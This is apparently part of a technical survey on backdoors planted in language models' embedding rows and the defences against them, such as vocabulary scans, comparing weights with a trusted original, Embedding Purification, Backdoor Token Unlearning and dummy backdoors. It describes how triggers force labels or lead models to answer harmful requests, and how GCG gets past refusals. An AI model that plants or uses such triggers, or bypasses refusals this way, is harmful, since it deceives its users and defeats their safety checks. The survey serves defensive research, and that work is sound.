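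The number of weights an edit changes is weak evidence of whether it found the right place, even when that number is very small. The single neuron accounts for 0.0005% of Llama-3.2-1B, or three times as many numbers as one of its embedding rows. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, report that changing six numbers gave a small digit-recognition network a fully effective backdoor. In three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, edits to between 0.02% and 0.11% of the weights reached 100% attack success. Yet an unsuccessful edit to one of these versions changed 11.3 million weights, far more than the 119,300 in the successful edit to the same version. Wang and colleagues warn that a list of changed weights doesn't by itself establish what caused the response to the trigger.

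### Does locating a behaviour help to edit it?

The same problem arises with facts in ordinary models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) first estimated where GPT-J stored each of 652 facts, then tested whether edits worked best in those places.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, which resembles the corrupt-and-restore tests on Gaperon. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", restored the original MLP outputs around one layer, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. They then edited one MLP to make the model give a false answer. With p for the probability of that false answer, the edit's score was

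(p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises p from 2% to 51% scores 0.5, and one that raises it to 100% scores 1. The average score was 0.99 at layer 6 and above 0.96 at every other layer tested except the last.

Edit scores should rise with tracing results if edits work best where the model stores the fact, but the correlation between the two was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

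That comparison is less striking than it sounds. Edits to layers other than the last nearly always worked, so most of the variation probably came from failures in the last layer, leaving little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and GPT-2 XL. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, the tracing results explained only about another 3% of the variation.

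Their explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The same could be true of a trigger. When an edited row changes the label of nearly every negative review, this shows that the row can outweigh the evidence from all the other words. The study covers short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for other behaviours and larger models.

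In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) compared edits at chosen sites with equally well-optimised edits at random sites. They tried to make the answers of Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. They used a probe to choose the 16 heads whose internal vectors best distinguished true answers from false ones. The best edit to those heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices throughout the model. The best edits to 16 random heads were often just as effective, so the first result is not strong evidence that truthfulness is stored in the chosen heads.

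Restricting the edit to one head still did not support the claim that a successful edit shows where behaviour is stored. When 24 randomly chosen heads were edited one at a time, five of the edits worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and the probe had rated none of those five heads highly.

With a cruder edit, based on the average difference between true and false answers, editing the 16 selected heads worked clearly better than editing random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. That difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each site. Embedding surgery is also a crude edit based on an average, while embedding poisoning is an optimised one. Neither a weak result from surgery nor a strong result from poisoning therefore shows whether the embedding matrix is the right site. The matching control for embedding poisoning would learn the same number of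 weights at randomly chosen sites in the same classifier.

Wang and Veitch distinguish two standards of evidence. A successful edit always meets the first, which is to show that editing that site can change the behaviour. To monitor a behaviour by watching one site, however, an auditor needs evidence that the site is unique, or at least necessary. An altered embedding row meets this second standard if it is the only part of the model that someone has edited. If the model's history is unknown, a clean embedding matrix can't rule out a backdoor in the last MLP.

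### What embedding rows hold in ordinary models

Embedding rows in ordinary models hold some information about what words mean. For example, Tigges and colleagues could separate positive from negative adjectives using only GPT-2's embedding rows. But much of what people would call a name's meaning forms only in later layers.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026) reproduces an example in which researchers translated a model's internal vector for "Wales" into words at each layer as the model processed "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the translation described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a title held by royal women, and by layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. It didn't identify Diana until layer 6. The embedding row for "Wales" may contain something about the country, but the model has to combine information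 from several tokens to identify Diana. This is a single example, and the researchers interpreted the translations by hand.

Showing that a model needs certain embeddings to produce an output is weak evidence that they store it, for facts as well as trigger phrases. In one of Hase and colleagues' examples, GPT-J completed "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92.3%. Adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduced the probability to 0.1%. But the tokeniser splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", which also occur in many other words, so their embeddings can hardly be where the model stores the Space Needle's location.

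Causal tracing instead points to MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. This pattern is an average with many exceptions. For some of the 652 facts traced, the method pointed to the first three layers or to layers 16 to 20.

In an untied model, the embedding row of a token that never occurs in the training data keeps its random starting values, apart from any weight decay. If the token makes the model behave strangely, training can't have stored that behaviour in the row. It must come from the way later layers respond to an unfamiliar vector.

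### Models with extra token memory

Some recent models have extra tables that work like embedding matrices but feed into later layers. Google's Gemma 3n, for example, has per-layer embeddings, which give each token its own small vector in every layer. According to Sadhukhan and colleagues, these vectors have 256 numbers in one version of the model, while the ordinary MLP beside them is 16,384 units wide.

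Sadhukhan and colleagues' own design, which they tested in models with about 350 million and 1 billion parameters, gives the table a larger role. In some layers it replaces one of the MLP's matrices:

y = W_d ( SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ U[t] )

U[t] is the token's row in that layer's table, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The matrix W_g and the function SiLU form a gate that depends on the context, and W_d turns the result into the layer's output. All tokens share both matrices.

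In one demonstration, the input mentioned Spain and the model wrote about Madrid. When the researchers replaced Spain's rows in these tables with Germany's and left the text unchanged, the model wrote about Berlin. They take such results as a sign that the rows contain a lot of factual knowledge.

Yet the same paper calls the rows "address vectors", which retrieve information from W_d. The information about Berlin could therefore be in the shared matrix, with Germany's row only selecting it. The swap doesn't show whether the information is in the row or in W_d, because W_d was the same before and after. Editing an embedding row leaves the same ambiguity, which remains here even though the design was meant to tie knowledge to individual tokens.

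Engram, the design that Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced, looks up short sequences of two or three tokens instead of single ones. In their 26.7-billion-parameter model, the tables hold 5.7 billion parameters and feed into layers 2 and 15. For a retrieved vector e and the model's current internal vector h, the memory supplies

α W_V e, where α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

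Here norm rescales a vector, d is its length, and σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector doesn't suit the context, α is close to zero and the memory has little effect. An ordinary embedding row has no such gate, so it always enters the first layer in full.

When Cheng and colleagues switched this memory off after training, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual questions but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the memory is the main store of factual knowledge. They acknowledge that removing it also deprives later layers of an input they were trained with, so some of the loss may be general damage. The large difference between the two kinds of task is better evidence for their conclusion than the loss on facts alone, because general damage should have hurt both.

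The lookup also seems to reduce the early processing needed to assemble names. Layer 5 of the model with Engram most resembled about layer 12 of a comparable model without it.

However, a fixed lookup is limited because it returns the same row in every context. *MoME* (2026) gives the example of "python", which can mean an animal or a programming language but has only one row in a standard token table. MoME's design uses the context to choose between several rows. Engram has a related problem when a short sequence occurs in many unrelated sentences.

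Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, tested whether editing only such a memory can update a model's facts. They report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use this kind of memory, so the question now extends beyond experimental models. The table compares their method with two others on CounterFact, a dataset of altered facts, with scores in per cent. Memory fine-tuning also changes only the memory, while MoEEdit is an editing method for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many parallel MLPs.

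| Method | Edited prompts | New wordings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| Memory fine-tuning (subject only) | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |

All three methods succeed on the edited prompts, so that column can't be used to tell which site is better. The methods differ in the other columns, but the largest gap on new wordings, 38 points, is between the two that edit the same memory. A new wording can look up rows that the edit didn't change, and EngramEdit reduces this problem by using several wordings of each fact and adjusting their shared rows together. The gap therefore comes from how the researchers edited the memory.

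## Finding and removing altered embedding rows

A user who suspects that someone has altered an embedding row can try tokens one at a time to see whether any of them controls the label the model predicts, or compare the embedding matrix with a copy from a trusted source.

### Scanning the vocabulary

Along with their attack, Kurita and colleagues proposed scanning the whole vocabulary for trigger words. They inserted each word into sample texts, measured how often it flipped the label, and plotted this rate against the word's frequency in a corpus of books. In the poisoned SST-2 and OffensEval models, the trigger words flipped far more labels than other rare words, which made them easy to identify. The triggers stood out less in the Enron model, where the attack was weaker, because the scan relies on how often a trigger flips the label.

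Yang and colleagues recommend a similar check, though they give no results for it. The user inserts each rare word in turn into sentences from a small clean test set and compares the model's accuracy across words. If the set has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, a working trigger makes the model give all 100 the same label, so accuracy falls to 50%.

The scan takes little compute for a classifier. BERT-base has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so trying each one in 100 texts takes 30,522 × 100 = 3,052,200 runs of the model. A machine that classifies 1,000 short texts a second would finish in about 51 minutes.

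A hundred texts are enough because an altered row has such a large effect. Yang and colleagues' unaltered SST-2 classifier mislabelled 8.96% of negative reviews, so it should mislabel about nine of 100 negative reviews containing a harmless token. Their learned row caused all negative reviews to be mislabelled, and even their weakest one, on Amazon reviews, would do so for about 73 in 100. Words of praise will also change some labels, but most of them are common, so a rare string that has more influence than "excellent" is suspicious.

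The auditor needs texts from every class, because a trigger for "positive" has no visible effect on a review that is already positive. Short texts are better than long ones, since they take less computation and a single trigger has more influence in them. It is also better to insert tokens by ID than to type them as words, because typed text may never produce some of the word pieces in the vocabulary.

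Scanning single tokens can miss a backdoor that responds only to several words together. BERT's vocabulary contains about 466 million pairs of tokens, and trying each pair in 100 texts would take about 46.6 billion runs. It contains about 4.7 trillion sets of three, the size Yang, Lin and colleagues used. They also trained their model to ignore incomplete sets, so testing a single word from the set shows little sign of the backdoor.

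### Scanning text generators

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but a text generator can write anything, so an auditor checking a generator must first decide which outputs would show that a trigger worked. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue, in a post on the online forum LessWrong, that nobody can defend a model against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Their example is the prompt "Respond Spanish:", which makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish. The prompt changes the model's behaviour much as a trigger would, but no attacker planted that behaviour.

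The researchers therefore assumed the backdoor's aim was known and tested whether a scan could find the trigger. They used poisoned fine-tuning to plant backdoors in six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one set of models, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. They then tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random vocabulary tokens on new harmful prompts. The planted trigger was among the candidates, so the experiment tested whether it stood out from the others, not whether a search would have come across it.

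The planted trigger had a high success rate in most of the models, including above 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. But many other tokens also worked, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. The poisoned training had weakened the models' refusals in general, so a token that got past them was not necessarily the attacker's.

A one-row edit should be easier to find in this respect, because it doesn't change refusals on prompts without the trigger. A scan may still turn up other tokens that weaken refusals, but only ones that did so in the original model. EmbedX also trains the later layers, so a scan could turn up tokens that didn't weaken refusals before.

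Having to test each token in several positions adds to the work of finding a trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) moved triggers to the start, middle and end of harmful prompts. They conclude that position has little effect, and the differences were moderate for most of their backdoors. But one backdoor in Llama-2-7B worked on 66% of prompts with the trigger at the start and only 18% with it at the end, so an auditor who tried only the end could easily have missed it. Llama-3.2-1B has 128,256 tokens, so testing each one in 100 prompts and three positions would mean generating and judging about 38 million answers.

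Scanning only rare tokens would take less compute, but it would miss attacks like EmbedX that also work with common words. Trigger phrases are even harder to find. The French trigger in Gaperon is nine tokens in a particular arrangement, which no scan of single tokens would reproduce.

An auditor can also use an algorithm to construct the trigger. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to choose tokens that make a given response more likely, and swaps them in step by step. When Hughes and colleagues ran it on their models, it found general ways to bypass refusals but never the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded changes in the model's internal direction for refusal bypassed refusals more effectively, but also found no triggers.

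A method based on second derivatives did better, recovering 42% of the triggers. It measures how strongly a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. The idea is that a planted trigger disconnects those weights from the decision to refuse, whereas an ordinary jailbreak only lowers their output. All these backdoors came from poisoned fine-tuning, so we can't infer from this result how often the method would find an altered embedding row.

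### Comparing rows with a trusted original

A defender who has the original weights can find an altered row without knowing the attacker's aim, because the row differs from the original whatever it makes the model do.

Altered rows are easiest to find when someone has edited a published model and uploaded it again without further training. Kurita and colleagues suggest comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. A different checksum shows that the file has changed, but not where. The user can then subtract the original embedding matrix from the suspect one, which should leave zeros in every row except those the attacker edited. Both checks require a trustworthy original source.

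If the suspect model is a fine-tuned classifier, subtraction is less conclusive because ordinary training also moves rows. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, developed a method called Embedding Purification for this case. Write δᵢ for the difference between token i's row in the suspect model and its row in the original pretrained BERT, and fᵢ for the token's frequency in ordinary text. The method gives each token the score

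‖δᵢ‖ / log max(fᵢ, 20)

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of the difference.

The division by log frequency comes from a theory of training as a random walk, in which weights move away from their starting point roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A row takes a step mainly when its token occurs, so the rows of common words should move further. The minimum of 20 keeps the denominator from approaching zero. The denominator is about 3.0 for a token that occurs 20 times or fewer and 13.8 for one that occurs a million times, so the common token's row must move 4.6 times as far to get the same score.

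In Zhang and colleagues' SST-2 example, the trigger scored 0.4353 and all other words scored below 0.1. The random-walk theory only loosely describes fine-tuning with Adam, so this measured gap supports the method better than the derivation does.

The optimiser calculations above suggest why the gap can be so wide for embedding poisoning. With AdamW, clean fine-tuning shortens the row of an unused token by about 0.13%. A learned replacement of the same length, if it is at right angles to the original, lies about 1.4 times the row's length away, roughly a thousand times further than clean fine-tuning moves the row. An auditor should compare whole vectors instead of their lengths, because Yang and colleagues' rescaling leaves the row's length unchanged.

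Embedding Purification then resets the 200 highest-scoring rows to their pretrained values. Nearly all of them will be free of backdoors, but 200 rows are only 0.7% of the vocabulary, and resetting them has little effect on accuracy. Resetting 100 rows gave similar results, while resetting more than 1,000 could lower clean accuracy slightly.

The score could also shorten a vocabulary scan. Trying only the 200 highest-scoring tokens in 100 texts takes 20,000 runs instead of 3 million. If one of them forces a label, the user has found both an abnormal change in the weights and a matching effect on the output, which is better evidence than either alone.

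### Mixing in the original weights

Resetting rows can't remove a backdoor from the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined purification with Fine-mixing, which replaces a random selection of the suspect model's other weights with the original pretrained ones:

w_mixed = m ⊙ w_suspect + (1 − m) ⊙ w_original

Each entry of m is 0 or 1, chosen at random. The user then fine-tunes the mixture on a few clean examples, 64 in most experiments. The original weights were not trained on the task, so accuracy falls if the user replaces too many of the suspect weights with them. Zhang and colleagues raised the share of suspect weights until accuracy passed a set minimum, 89% for SST-2.

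Fine-tuning alone on the 64 examples left the attack success rate of embedding poisoning on SST-2 at 100%, as expected when the clean examples rarely or never contain the trigger. The table shows the combined effect of mixing and purification. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Task | Before | After mixing and purification |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 / 92.55 | 14.25 / 89.56 |
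| IMDb | 100 / 93.12 | 7.30 / 91.30 |
| Amazon | 100 / 95.48 | 5.90 / 93.15 |
| QQP | 99.98 / 91.38 | 15.40 / 82.32 |
| QNLI | 96.23 / 91.56 | 29.52 / 82.83 |

The remaining 14.25% on SST-2 may not come from the backdoor, because the repaired classifier gets about one review in ten wrong anyway. The same applies to QNLI, where it gets 17% of cases wrong. On the two sentence-pair tasks, however, the repair lowered accuracy by about nine points, which many users would not accept.

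Zhang and colleagues also tested mixing with and without purification, which helps separate their effects. They compared the random method with a selective one, which keeps the suspect weights that changed most. The table gives attack success rates on SST-2. In these tests, the surgery attack also trained the rest of the model on poisoned text.

| Attack | Suspect weights kept | Mixing alone | With purification |
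|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding poisoning | Random | 44.63 | 14.25 |
| Embedding poisoning | Those that changed most | 100 | 13.55 |
| Embedding surgery | Random | 11.71 | 14.64 |
| Embedding surgery | Those that changed most | 4.96 | 11.94 |

Without purification, selective mixing failed completely against embedding poisoning. This makes sense because the selective method keeps large changes, and the attacker's changes to the trigger's row are among the largest in the model. Random mixing kept 40% of the suspect weights in this test, or about 307 of the row's 768 numbers, and the backdoor still worked almost half the time.

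Adding purification to mixing did not improve the defense against embedding surgery. The backdoor in that attack also depends on the trained layers, and mixing alone was enough to disrupt them. Attack success rates were a few points higher with purification than without it, perhaps because the two versions kept different shares of the suspect weights.

The best evidence of purification's own effect comes from adding it to pruning, which sets some weights to zero and then fine-tunes the model. Pruning alone left all seven backdoors in the SST-2 comparison at 100%. With purification added, the four that did not edit rows directly stayed at 100%, while the three that used embedding poisoning or surgery fell to about 11% on average. So resetting rows removes backdoors that depend on an edited row but has almost no effect on others.

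For a pure one-row edit, mixing may therefore be unnecessary, since restoring the row would be enough if the user could be sure that nothing else had changed. Mixing helps protect against changes elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also tested a backdoor designed to leave little trace in the embedding matrix. Random mixing with purification still cut its success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 21.85%, but the selective version left it at 59.46%.

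### Ranking individual weights

A later paper from the same group tries to find the altered numbers individually instead of replacing weights at random. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, score each weight by

rᵢ = δᵢ² / Hᵢ

where δᵢ is the change in the weight since pretraining and Hᵢ measures how sharply the loss on clean data curves as that weight changes. They estimate Hᵢ from the average squared gradient on a few clean examples. According to their theory, ordinary fine-tuning moves a weight further where this curvature is larger, so a large change with little curvature is suspicious. A trigger's row fits that description well. Clean texts give it almost no gradient, yet it has moved.

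Embedding poisoning makes a good test because the experimenters know which weights the attacker changed. Ranking weights by the squared change δᵢ² alone put 95.4% of the altered weights in the top 1%, and the full score, which also uses curvature, put 98.7% there. Most of the information is therefore in the size of the change, and curvature adds a little. The top 1% of a BERT-sized model still contains about 1.1 million weights, and only a few hundred of them belong to the trigger's row. Scoring whole rows narrows the search much more because it combines weak evidence from 768 weights for the same token.

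The method pulls each suspicious weight back towards its original value, in proportion to the estimated probability that it is poisoned, and then fine-tunes the model on eight clean examples per class. Against embedding poisoning, it reduced the average attack success rate to 11.49%, compared with 17.67% for Fine-mixing.

The method can also help when a user doesn't know which version of a model the attacker started from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced the original with another clean model of the same design, such as a RoBERTa adapted to legal text. On ordinary poisoned backdoors, this changed the average attack success rate after the repair from 28.80% to 26.54% for BERT and from 18.40% to 26.98% for RoBERTa. They acknowledge that the method can't work if the reference model already contains the backdoor.

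### Watching the embeddings during training

Some users train a model themselves on text they don't fully trust. They have the poisoned examples as well as the weights, so they can observe a backdoor as it forms during training. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses these observations to find trigger tokens.

In one experiment, BERT was trained in two ways on a version of SST-2 poisoned with rare-word triggers. The trigger rows moved almost 0.1 further than the clean rows when only the embedding matrix was trained, but only about 0.01 further when all the weights were trained. With everything else frozen, the association between trigger and label has to form in the embeddings, where it is easier to see.

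The trigger's link with a label moves its row the most, and frequency does not explain the movement. When the researchers inserted the trigger into the same share of texts without changing the labels, its row moved much less. Zhang and colleagues' account, in which a trigger drifts partly because it is so common in the poisoned data, therefore seems incomplete.

The method has three rounds of detection, each flagging the rows that moved most (5% of the vocabulary in the published algorithm).

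1. Train the embedding matrix with the rest of the model frozen.
2. Remove the transformer layers, attach the classifier directly to the embeddings, and train the embeddings again.
3. Delete the tokens flagged in the second round from the data and repeat the second round.

Each round works better against a different kind of trigger. On SST-2, rare-word triggers still succeeded 17.21% of the time after the first round alone and 7.81% after the second alone. For triggers based on sentence structure, the rates were 29.89% after the first round alone and 37.49% after the second alone.

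The user then trains the full model on the suspect data and repairs the flagged rows one number at a time. With E for the embedding matrix before training and E′ for the matrix after it, the repaired value of number i in token t's row is

E′[t]ᵢ, if |E′[t]ᵢ − E[t]ᵢ| < d

E′[pad]ᵢ, otherwise

where d is the average distance that rows moved and "pad" is the padding token, which only fills up short texts and carries no meaning. Numbers that changed little stay as they are, so an innocent word in the flagged set keeps part of its meaning. Finally, the user fine-tunes the model on a small amount of clean data.

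The table gives attack success rates before and after the defence.

| Trigger | SST-2 | OLID (offensive tweets) | AG News (headlines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 → 5.97 | 100 → 4.04 | 100 → 0.83 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 → 5.50 | 100 → 5.17 | 100 → 1.58 |
| Writing style | 54.72 → 6.79 | 52.33 → 5.33 | 73.72 → 11.47 |
| Sentence structure | 90.46 → 24.36 | 97.61 → 12.77 | 100 → 37.39 |

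Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. When only 0.7% of the SST-2 training examples contained a trigger sentence, the defence still cut the attack's success rate from 92.37% to 7.36%. It was weakest against triggers based on sentence structure, which have no fixed token to erase. Jiang and colleagues note that such sentences often contain words like "when" and "if", so the method can still weaken the backdoor through those words.

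The choice of replacement for the flagged values matters a great deal. When the researchers used values from the pretrained model's rows, as Embedding Purification does, the fixed-sentence trigger still worked 99.88% of the time. When they used the padding token's values, the rate fell to about 5%. The trigger was a sentence of ordinary words, and the full model had probably learned to recognise those words from nearly normal rows. Restoring the normal rows would then change very little, while the padding values stop the model from processing the words properly. This fits the pruning result, where resetting rows to their pretrained values did not help against backdoors stored mainly in other weights.

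Jiang and colleagues also tried a similar repair in each of the first five transformer layers, setting to zero any weight that had changed more than the layer's average. The backdoors often survived, and they conclude that changes in those layers have little connection with the backdoor. But for rare-word triggers, the repair lowered clean accuracy to between 51% and 68%, not far above chance. Because those repaired models could hardly classify reviews, their results are poor evidence about where the backdoor was.

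Backdoor Token Unlearning addresses poisoned training data rather than an altered download. It finds tokens whose rows move during the user's own training, so it works only if the trigger is in the user's data. If an attacker has already edited the row for "cf" and the user's data never contain "cf", the row gets no gradient and hardly moves. The method would then rank that row among the least suspicious in the vocabulary.

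### RAP: an edited row as a defence

A defender can also edit an embedding row. In RAP, a defence by Yang, Lin and colleagues, the defender trains a rare word's row so that inserting the word moderately lowers the classifier's confidence on clean text. The defender then inserts the word into every incoming text. If a trigger determines the label, the confidence should hardly change, so the defender rejects texts that show little change.

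For example, suppose the word lowers a clean review's probability of being positive from 90% to 70%. In log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), this is a fall from 2.20 to 0.85. If a trigger has raised another review to 99.9%, or 6.91 in log-odds, the same fall leaves it at 5.56, or 99.6%, a drop of 0.3 percentage points compared with 20 for the clean review.

RAP didn't stop embedding poisoning in Zhang and colleagues' tests on SST-2, where the attack success rate stayed at 100%. This is surprising because RAP had cut the rates for two ordinary rare-word backdoors to 14.86% and 20.27%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the failure. ONION reduced the rate for embedding poisoning to 20.32%. It uses a separate language model to delete words that make a sentence less natural, so it doesn't depend on how the suspect classifier responds. It should be less useful when the trigger is an ordinary word that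 fits the sentence.

RAP was also weak in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, where rare-word triggers still worked 100% of the time on SST-2 and 84.82% on AG News. But they had adapted RAP to filter training data, whereas its designers meant it to screen texts for a finished model. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests, RAP reduced the success rate of ordinary trigger-word attacks to an average of 22.98% for BERT and 21.34% for RoBERTa. RAP's success evidently depends on how the defender applies it, and it did poorly in the one test above that used a learned embedding row.

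### Removing backdoors from text generators

A defender may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) do this by adding a second backdoor with a trigger they know, then training the model to ignore that trigger.

The method relies on different backdoors having similar effects inside the model. To measure this, they averaged the change that each trigger caused in the model's internal vectors:

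c(t) = average of h(x with t) − h(x)

Here h(x) is the vector at the last token of prompt x in a given layer. When two triggers were of the same type and both made the model answer harmful requests, the changes they caused in h(x) had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that some of this similarity may arise because the triggers lead to similar answers.

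In Llama-3.1-8B, an unknown word-type trigger worked on 83.84% of harmful prompts. After the researchers added and removed the dummy backdoor, it worked on 1.01%, or one prompt out of 99. They counted any answer without a refusal as a successful attack, so a model that refused everything would also have had a low success rate for attacks. But Llama-3.1-8B's helpfulness score on ordinary requests rose slightly, from 5.30 to 5.44 out of 10.

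The table compares other defences on the same backdoor. CROW and BEEAR are two earlier methods for removing backdoors from text generators.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% | 5.30 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58% | 5.40 |
| Pruning | 74.75% | 5.49 |
| CROW | 75.76% | 5.16 |
| BEEAR | 8.08% | 1.59 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% | 5.44 |

The defender has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove an attacker's backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest adding several dummy backdoors with different aims, though this would take more resources and might harm the model.

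They tested backdoors created by poisoned fine-tuning, mostly with low-rank adapters, rather than by embedding edits. The method might still work on an edited row if the row suppresses refusals through the same later layers. But training only adapters would leave the attacker's row in the embedding matrix, and the backdoor could return if later fine-tuning restored the model's response to that row.

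Li, Han and colleagues use a more selective method, DeCNIP, which removes individual neurons. It first searches for tokens that make the model process harmful prompts more like harmless ones, then finds and prunes the neurons most closely connected with this effect. Across six open models, pruning about 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success rates by more than 95% in relative terms, while the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

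Li, Han and colleagues criticise earlier defences for missing attacks that edit weights directly. However, the three attacks they use to explain how triggers work, BadNet, VPI and SleeperAgent, all plant the backdoor by training on prompts that contain the trigger. These experiments don't show how their pruning method would handle a single altered embedding row. Such a row may activate the same neurons as ordinary text, as a learned vector for "positive" presumably does in a sentiment classifier. Pruning those neurons could then damage the model's normal performance, while restoring the original row would not.

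### What each check requires

Which check a user can run depends mostly on what they have besides the suspect model.

| Check | What the user needs | Result on a one-row edit |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary scan | Sample texts and a list of outputs to watch for | Recommended by Yang and colleagues, without results |
| Embedding Purification with Fine-mixing | Original weights, word frequencies and some clean examples | 100% → 14.25% (SST-2) |
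| Ranking individual weights | A clean model of the same design and a few clean examples | 11.49% left on average |
| Backdoor Token Unlearning | The poisoned training data and some clean examples | Not tested |
| RAP | Clean texts for learning the defensive row | Still 100% (SST-2) |
| Curvature-based trigger recovery | The attacker's aim | Not tested |
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's aim and matching examples | Not tested |

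If a model is a fine-tuned copy of a well-known one, users can usually download the original weights for free, so comparing embedding rows is the obvious first step. Without a trusted original, users of a classifier can still scan the vocabulary for triggers, because they know the possible labels. Users of a text generator have no comparable test if they lack a reference model and don't know the attacker's aim.
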